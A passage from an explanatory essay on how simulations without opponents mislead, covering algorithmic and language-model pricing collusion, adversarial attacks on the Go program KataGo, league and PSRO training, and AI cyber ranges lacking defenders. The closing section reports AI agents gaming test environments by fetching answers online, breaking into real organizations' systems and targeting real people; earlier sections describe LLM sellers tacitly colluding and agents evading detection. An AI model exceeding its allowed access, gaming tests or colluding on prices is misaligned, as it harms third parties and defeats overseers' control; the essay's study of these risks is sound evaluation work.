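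The trained sellers also missed chances to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a scripted rival that charged a high price until a seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 trained sellers, 77 percent undercut it within four rounds and so lost the high prices.

### Training before launch or in the live market

The breakdown lasts only as long as the sellers can't learn, so how much it matters in practice depends on where firms train their software. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that firms have to train offline, before launch. Their sellers needed more than two million rounds on average to settle. At one price every five minutes, that would take about 19 years, and a real firm would lose money on many of the random prices it tried during that time.

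Sellers adapt to a new rival faster than they first learned. In the 2020 rematch, they settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, without any random exploration, but this still took tens of thousands of rounds. 30,000 rounds take about three and a half months if a seller changes its price every five minutes, and eight years if it does so ten times a day. In eight years, its rivals may well have replaced their software. Trained sellers could therefore rebuild high prices in a fast online market but probably not in a slow one.

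There is little evidence about what firms do in practice. Calvano and colleagues say that firms presumably train offline, but that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing. Competing firms may also buy their software from the same vendor. If that vendor installed two policies that had trained together, each would face the rival it had trained against, and the high prices could persist after launch.

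### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how adopting it affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it by testing each station's pricing for structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in several markers of algorithmic pricing. Most breaks came around the time the software became widely available.

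A station might also adopt software because its local market is already changing, and the software would then appear to have caused the change. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the adoption decisions of its brand's headquarters, which is less likely to be reacting to conditions in one town.

An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only for stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by 28 percent if both did. The increase probably came from weaker competition, because better demand estimates should also have helped stations without competitors.

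The method leaves some doubt about which stations adopted the software and when, because a new manager or a change in company policy could also cause a break. Random mistakes about adoption would probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one. It would be more serious if headquarters introduced other changes along with the software, but to explain the result, those changes would also have to raise margins mainly where the competing station had adopted.

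Even if the estimates are right, they don't contradict the breakdown result, because nobody outside the firms knows what the software does. The stations' algorithms may have kept learning in the live market, or come from the same vendor. They may also follow simple rules, such as matching a rival's price within minutes, which discourage price cuts without any training. The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices when competitors both use it, but it isn't evidence that two separately trained programs will collude when they first meet.

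### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) argues that language models should be taken seriously as pricing agents partly because they avoid the long training that limits Q-learning. In 2024, Fish and colleagues showed that two GPT-4 agents told to maximize long-run profit soon charged high prices in the same kind of market without communicating, as Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

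These agents haven't trained against one particular seller, so they can't overfit to it as a Q-learning seller does. But two copies of a model still tend to react similarly to the same history. Several recent experiments have varied how different the sellers are.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that two copies of a DeepSeek model raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 percent when one copy was optimizing only for immediate profit, and 7 percent when one had no access to its rival's past prices. With five copies, prices were only 3 percent above the competitive level.

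In the same study, a language model also faced a Q-learning seller that had trained against another Q-learning seller. Prices were 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning seller was frozen and 8 percent above it when it kept learning. This agrees with the rematching experiments, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs lasted at most 1,000 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning sellers need to adjust to a new rival. The study also reports an exploration rate that fades a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. If the researchers used that rate in pre-training, the Q-learning seller tried only about 250 random prices and may never have learned to play well against anyone.

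Lee tested whether different companies' language models can keep prices high together. Four sellers used small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers earned 79 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers earned none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

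Overall, markets with a mix of models didn't differ significantly from markets with one model. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models took part mattered more than whether they were all the same. Gemini started with the highest prices and tended to pull the others up, but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so a competitor whose developers had studied it could easily exploit it.

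Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market in which the products are identical and all customers buy from the cheapest seller. They ran every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms, and 25 of the 28 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Language models could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they were given the full price history and set a new price every round. When they were given only a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose a set of probabilities from which the system drew their prices, they moved toward the competitive price.

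The language models profited against the standard algorithms by adapting faster, and the second type did so by undercutting rivals that were still learning. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price they could have charged would have earned. A firm that tested its language model only against slow learners would therefore overestimate its profits in a market where competitors use faster-learning algorithms.

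## Go programs trained by playing themselves

The pricing programs in the previous section each trained against one rival and failed to keep their prices high against another. The obvious fix is to train against more opponents, and the easiest opponent to find is another copy of the agent. Go programs have trained this way for years and now play far better than any human. Go is also a clean test because a computer can simulate it exactly, with the same board and rules in training as in a real match. If a program does unexpectedly badly in a match, the cause has to be the opponent.

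### Learning from copies

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned by self-play:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, a neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these to search ahead. The amount of search per move is measured in visits.
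2. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner more accurately.
3. The improved network plays the next games, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without making progress. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent prefers rock and trains against a copy of itself, it learns to play paper. The copy then plays paper too, so the agent switches to scissors, and later back to rock.

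Fictitious play avoids the cycle by training the agent against the average of all its past strategies. An agent that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors once its past moves include enough paper. In the long run, each move makes up a third of the total. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) notes that this average approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

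In such games an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent. Exploitability measures how far a strategy π falls short of that:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here *u*(π′, π) is what an opponent using π′ earns on average against π, and *v* is what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, *v* is 0. A player who always plays rock loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper, and so has an exploitability of 1. A player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses 0.25 a game on average to that opponent. A player who mixes the three equally averages 0 against every opponent and has an exploitability of 0. The drawback is that this player also averages only 0 against someone who always plays rock, whom a player could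 beat every game by always playing paper.

Nobody can calculate this maximum for Go, which has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible states. Self-play covers only the tiny fraction that arises when two copies of the program play each other. If neither copy ever attacks in a certain way, the program gets no practice defending against that attack. Still, there was reason to hope that this wouldn't matter much, since any exploit that is easy to find should come up during self-play, and the program should then learn to counter it.

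### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that hope by freezing KataGo and training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo, and faced later versions and more search as it began to win.

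The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack stopped working completely once KataGo followed a simple rule about when it could pass.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human in KataGo's place could easily capture the adversary's stones inside the ring first.

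This adversary, which used 600 visits per move, won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72 percent of 50 when it used ten million, at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

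Human amateurs can beat the adversary, which beats the superhuman KataGo, which beats everyone else, including those amateurs. Other researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players improve. If both sides play black equally often, perfect play would give each a 50 percent chance of winning. KataGo's exploitability, meaning how far the best possible opponent can push its win rate below that level, is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50 at 4,096 visits.

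KataGo does extremely well against opponents who don't adapt to it. In the first section's terms, nearly all of the loss comes from an opponent who does adapt, which is the opposite of what happened to the pricing programs.

Wang and colleagues used 2,223 GPU-days to train the adversary, equivalent to about six years on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Once the adversary had found the weakness, it was easier for others to exploit. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. People had practised against KataGo since 2019, apparently without noticing the weakness, so years of ordinary use can fail to reveal a flaw that an opponent looking for one would find.

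### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the retrained adversary won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

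*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, Tseng, McLean and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they built a new Go program that used a different type of neural network, a transformer. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows how often the attackers won for different amounts of search by the defending program. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's.

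| Defending program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | | 97% | | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | "Gift" | 91% | | | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Adapted ring | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more added positions | Larger ring | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
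| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| Transformer program | Adapted ring | | | 78% | 467% |

The added positions helped, since no new attack on those versions worked as well at 4,096 visits as the original had. But they did not prevent a different kind of attack, called the "gift" attack. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot capture back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

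Attackers can also build on earlier attacks. The attack with the larger ring started from the May 2023 adversary and needed only about 290 more GPU-days, 0.7 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo version it beat.

The nine rounds of attack and defence come closest of the three to adding competitors to a simulator. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In every round it soon won more than 95 percent of games against that attacker at 256 visits, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games against the final version at 512 visits, using another variation on the ring. Tests against only the known attackers would have missed this weakness and made KataGo look nearly safe. The new attack almost stopped working at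 4,096 visits, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat.

Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The defended program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues built the transformer to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might misjudge a shape that spans the whole board. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but theirs still lost 78 percent of games to an adapted ring attack, which suggests that convolution isn't the main cause. Training the attacker took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer, though most of that had already gone into the original adversary from which the attacker was adapted.

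They then suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the learner does gives it little reason to explore. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. Using 24 recorded games by the original adversary, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70 percent against an ordinary convolutional network and 24 percent against one that also had transformer layers. So a network can have this weakness without having played itself. Strong human players probably don't build and surround such rings very often either. If so, the lack of such positions in the training games would explain both results better than self-play does. The drop from 70 to 24 percent is encouraging, but it was measured against a fixed attack, and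 KataGo also learned to resist fixed attacks.

### Adding one opponent at a time

If missing opponents are the problem, training should search for them systematically. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, do this by building up a collection of strategies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method:

1. Start each player with one strategy, such as random play.
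2. Simulate games between all the strategies collected so far and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture, which says how often each player should use each strategy. The mixture can be an equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new strategy that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture, and add it to the collection.
5. Go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, and with rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best response to that is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is an equal mix, which no new strategy can beat. PSRO finds this mix only after collecting every move in the game. In Go, it would have to find a good mixture from a very small sample of the possible strategies. That sample is not guaranteed to include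 the ring attack, although Tseng and colleagues think PSRO might discover it.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how badly agents do without such a method. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random numbers, and then paired agents from different runs, much as economists later did with pricing programs. In laser tag, one of the games, two agents roam a map and score a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The scores below are the two agents' combined points. The last column shows the loss after training with a faster approximation of PSRO. In this version, ten levels of agents learn at the same time, each against a mixture drawn from its own level and those below.

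| Game | With training partner | With a stranger | Loss | Loss with PSRO approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | none |

(For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues give the losses as 62.5 and 8.2 percent, which don't match their own average scores.)

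A drop in the combined score means that the two agents tagged each other less often, not that one beat the other. Agents that gathered apples or looked for a path scored almost as well with an agent they hadn't trained with, presumably because they hardly needed to coordinate. An agent therefore doesn't always need varied opponents, but the laser tag results show that they can make a large difference.

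The computation PSRO needs grows quickly with the number of strategies and players. Each round trains a new strategy, often from scratch, and the table needs an entry for every combination of strategies. With ten strategies each, two players need 100 entries and five players need 100,000, and each entry takes many simulated games to estimate. The approximation avoids storing the table but runs a separate training process for every player at every level, or 20 processes for two players and ten levels. On the large map, the loss was 24.6 percent with three levels, 15.6 percent with five and 15.0 percent with ten. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the amount of experience the method needs.

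### A league with dedicated exploiters

StarCraft II players build up an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map, and many strategies beat one another in cycles. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that even fictitious play didn't produce strong agents for it. AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, therefore trained in a league with different kinds of opponents:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play against past and present members of the league, most often those that give them trouble, and also against themselves.
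- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Training resets the exploiters from time to time so that they look for something new. The adversary that beat KataGo wasn't a good all-round player, and an exploiter doesn't have to be one either. DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who practises one strategy to expose another player's flaws.

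The league had 12 agents, each trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days in all, and it produced almost 900 different players. Its strategies came partly from human play. The agents started by imitating human games, which alone placed them above 84 percent of ranked players, and a penalty during training kept them from straying too far from human play. The finished program ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

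AlphaStar's ranking comes from games on the official server under anonymous accounts, so people couldn't study it over many games and prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions didn't directly measure how well it would hold up under repeated play. Inside the league, the main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents were becoming more robust. But KataGo beat all its earlier attackers after nine rounds, and then lost to a new one. A similar test for AlphaStar would be to freeze the finished program and train a new exploiter against it for as long as the budget allowed.

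### Self-play for language models

Developers now also use self-play to train language models. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compares different opponents for language models that learn by playing competitive games, and finds that self-play works best. The gains carried over to opponents other than the model's own copies. Against four such opponents, the trained models' average win rate was about 30 percent higher than the baselines'.

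However, an average over four opponents can't show whether a fifth could exploit the model. KataGo would have done very well on such a test in 2022, even though it was exploitable. The useful measure is the win rate of an opponent trained specifically against the finished model. This would be easier to measure for small language models than it was for KataGo.

In other work, the "opponent" sets problems instead of competing. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model plays both a Challenger, which writes tasks, and a Solver, which answers them, and training improves both roles together. The Challenger can only write tasks the model can come up with, so it may well share the Solver's blind spots. *Search Self-play* (2025) criticizes earlier methods of this type for depending on what the model already knows. Its own problem-setter bases questions and answers on documents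 retrieved from outside the model. *GameSmith* (2026) varies the games by using synthesised ones for self-play. New documents and new games widen what the model meets in training, but neither necessarily includes a rival who studies the model.

### Why markets are harder than Go

Go is a favourable setting for all of this work because the rules never change, there are always two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy is safe even against an opponent who doesn't play one, so lowering exploitability is a sensible goal.

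The shop from the first section has no such protection. When two sellers compete on quantity, each brings 100 bottles in equilibrium and earns $100 a day. If the rival brings 150 instead, the price falls to $1.50 and the agent earns only $50. The rival's own earnings fall to $75, but it may accept that if it wants to drive the agent out of business. If a third seller arrives with 100 bottles, the price falls to $1.00 and nobody earns anything, even though the agent is still playing the equilibrium strategy for a market with two sellers.

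With more than two players, or when one side's gain isn't the other's loss, a game can also have several equilibria. Lanctot and colleagues warn that strategies trained against one equilibrium can overfit to it. PSRO could still supply varied opponents for simulated markets, including the trading simulators described earlier, but without the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games.

Training in a simulator also can't produce new products that its designers left out. The ring attack, though strange, consists of legal moves that KataGo could have made itself. But if simulated sellers can only choose prices and quantities, no amount of league play will produce a rival who delivers to the customer's door or sells a refillable bottle unless someone thinks of those options and programs them in.

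In other ways, a market agent is safer than KataGo. The adversary could specialize completely because it never had to play anyone else. A shop that could beat only one competitor would soon close, unless it could take enough business from that competitor to survive. KataGo's attackers could also practise for months against a frozen copy with no consequences for losing, whereas a rival shop usually has to experiment on real customers, which gives the agent time to respond. This advantage shrinks if the agent runs on a language model that anyone can rent, because a competitor can then set up its own copy, guess at the instructions, and practise in private before cutting prices.

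## Cyberattack tests without defenders

Leaving opponents out of a simulator also causes problems outside games and markets. Governments and AI companies test how well AI models can break into computer networks, to learn how much damage the models could do if misused. Many of these tests leave out the security team that might notice an intruder and remove it from a well-run real network.

### What a cyber range measures

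A cyber range is a simulated computer network, meant to be cut off from real ones, where people or AI agents can attack and defend without doing harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses ranges to test AI models. It gives an agent a goal, such as finding protected data, and lets it work alone over many steps.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. Simpler tests check one skill at a time, so the range mainly adds a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack.

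According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview had probably improved, because it also finished a second range, built around industrial equipment, that no model had finished before. The increase from 3 successes to 6 could be luck, since two equally good models with nine successes between them in 10 attempts each would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time.

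AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### An agent with no reason to be careful

In a range like this, an agent gets the same score whether a security team would have missed it or spotted it in the first minute. Its success rate shows how often it can reach the goal when nobody tries to stop it, which doesn't establish whether it could breach a defended network.

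Suppose that at each of *n* steps, defenders have a chance *d* of noticing the agent and removing it for good. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* when nobody is watching, its chance of success on the defended network is

$$p\,(1-d)^n$$

For an agent that finishes a 32-step attack 60 percent of the time when unopposed, this gives a success rate of 31 percent if *d* is 2 percent, 12 percent if *d* is 5 percent, and 2 percent if *d* is 10 percent. An undefended range cannot measure *d*, so an agent that scores 60 percent there could have almost any lower success rate on a defended network.

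The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same with and without defenders. An agent that knew an alert would end its run might act more cautiously, which would lower *d*. A careless run in an undefended range is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't be careful. Training in such a range would be worse than testing in one, because it would reward any actions that reached the goal, however conspicuous. More training could then make the agent less successful against defenders, just as more training raised the shop's price above its rival's.

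Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation from September 2026, suggests that attacking a network and going unnoticed are partly separate skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate evasion challenges, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. Someone who looked only at the network attack scores would have missed that evasion, the skill most relevant to a defended network, had hardly changed.

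### A harder network, still without a security team

AISI spent five months building a tougher range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

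AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had solved the simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by a technical fault. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattack requests in the public versions.

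The result rules out one explanation of the earlier scores, that models succeed only where the designers have left a way in. It doesn't show how models would do against defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no human or AI response to an attack. AISI had made the fixed parts of the simulator more realistic but still hadn't included defenders who respond to an attack.

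Some of the fixed parts of the test were also too easy. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at first, though the models still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human helper could improve them.

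The two successful models both score 100 percent on the undefended range, but their success rates would probably have differed against a security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If defenders had a 5 percent chance each hour of finding and removing the intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would succeed about 45 percent of the time and a 42.6-hour attack about 11 percent. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if the defenders react in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

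### What happens when defenders are present

Cyber exercises for people have included defenders for years. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes the sixteenth Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams protect critical systems under live attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for active defenders in tests of AI models too. A few researchers have begun to add defences to these tests.

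*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep access to a system after breaking in. It ran the same 128 tasks with the systems' built-in security controls on and off, and gave each agent three attempts per task. Turning the controls on lowered success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5 and 13.3 percent, so every agent lost at least half its successes. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error. However, these controls follow fixed rules and don't adapt to the intruder.

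Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added defenders that can. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four networks, first without defenders and then against AI defenders, either another Opus 4.6 or a smaller model. On the two simpler networks they counted flags, pieces of data the attacker had to find, and on the other two they counted the machines it fully controlled. The table shows the simpler networks with defenders covering every machine.

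| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company | 6 and 11 machines, in two sessions | 6 machines | 11 machines |
| Two critical organizations | 3 to 16 machines, depending on the session | 0 | 0 |

The zeros on the 30-machine network are less impressive than they look, because the defenders had made every server unreachable. The researchers scored only what the attacker captured, so the defenders weren't penalized for this. A real company couldn't do the same, because its customers need to reach its website. In Locked Shields, by contrast, the teams defending a power supplier also have to keep the electricity running.

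These defenders also did most of their work before the attacker made much progress. On the six-machine network, they finished their initial work within about 15 minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag even without defenders. The attacker failed mainly because the network was more secure, which is a change in the fixed environment, so the test shows little about how well the defenders could react to an intruder. The defense was much less effective when a defender guarded only one machine, and the attacker still took 4 of 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the larger one.

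On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker and tried to block it. The attacker still took over the network, but needed about 12 hours instead of 4. The drop from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence that the defender helped, because one of the two undefended sessions also ended with 6, in part due to crashed machines. The smaller defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but left the most important weaknesses in place and eventually locked itself out. The attacker did as well as it had alone, so detection is evidently of little use when the defender can't follow up.

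The comparison is least reliable for the last network. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the network, and it compromised only 3 machines in the first session, which lasted about four hours. The two defended runs lasted less than seven hours and less than five hours. In the shorter one, the smaller model put many of its protections in the wrong places, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure mainly to existing security measures. The attacker eventually got past those same measures when there was no defender, so a longer defended run might have ended differently.

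On both complex networks, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start and the administrators' passwords. Real defenders have these advantages too, but they rarely know that an attack will begin in half an hour. With so few runs, the safest conclusion is that defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success, and that the size of the reduction depends heavily on what they do. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops AI security agents, and others for one that runs cyber ranges, so independent tests would help.

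The researchers could also let a defender prepare the network, then remove it before the attack starts. Comparing the result with a run in which the defender stays would show how much its reactions add to its preparation.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to remain difficult because better models will improve both attack and defence. Scores would then stay below 100 percent but be harder to interpret. If the attacker and the defender both get twice as good, the score might stay the same while the danger to a company with an old defence grows. Testing every new attacker against the same defender would make the scores comparable, but developers could then tune an attacker to beat that defender, as researchers did against the Go program KataGo.

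### Break-ins at real organizations

Skills measured in a range without defenders can still work outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had exploited weaknesses in the test environment and retrieved the answers from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic reported on a review of more than 141,000 test runs. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic had found three instances in which its models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments and paused the tests.

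These organizations hadn't agreed to take part, and nobody had simplified their networks for the models, so the break-ins are direct evidence that some of the skill transfers. Three cases in 141,000 runs isn't a success rate, though, because in most runs the agent presumably had no way to reach a real system, or never tried. It is also unclear how well the organizations were defended. Anthropic found the cases in its own records, which may mean that the organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions or hadn't traced them to Anthropic.

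AISI made a third disclosure in August. While it was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models, some agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directed sustained, potentially harmful activity at real people and organizations. Britain's AI minister said that their actions had failed and that AISI had quickly stopped them. In at least one case, the agent needed a person's approval to go further. This fits the idea that a human response can determine whether an attack succeeds, but it is only one incident.

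Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several models to search a test copy of AISI's own professionally maintained cloud platform for configuration mistakes. AISI reports that they found several real ones, including one that nobody had noticed before. The staff were helping the models, so the test shows that models can find weaknesses in a well-maintained system, but not whether they could exploit those weaknesses while someone was trying to stop them.

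Many networks have much weaker protection. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He also thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he doesn't see the Zero Energy result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

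These views are compatible because an undefended range can be a fairly accurate simulator of an undefended network. Suppose a model succeeds on every unwatched network and on 10 percent of the rest, which have good security teams. It succeeds on 46 percent overall if 40 percent of networks are unwatched, but on only about 15 percent if 5 percent are. Attackers can also choose their targets, whereas a shop can seldom choose a street that rivals will avoid. Even if few networks are unwatched, an attacker who tries enough of them will probably find one. Estimating the danger therefore requires both better ranges and a survey of how real organizations monitor their networks.
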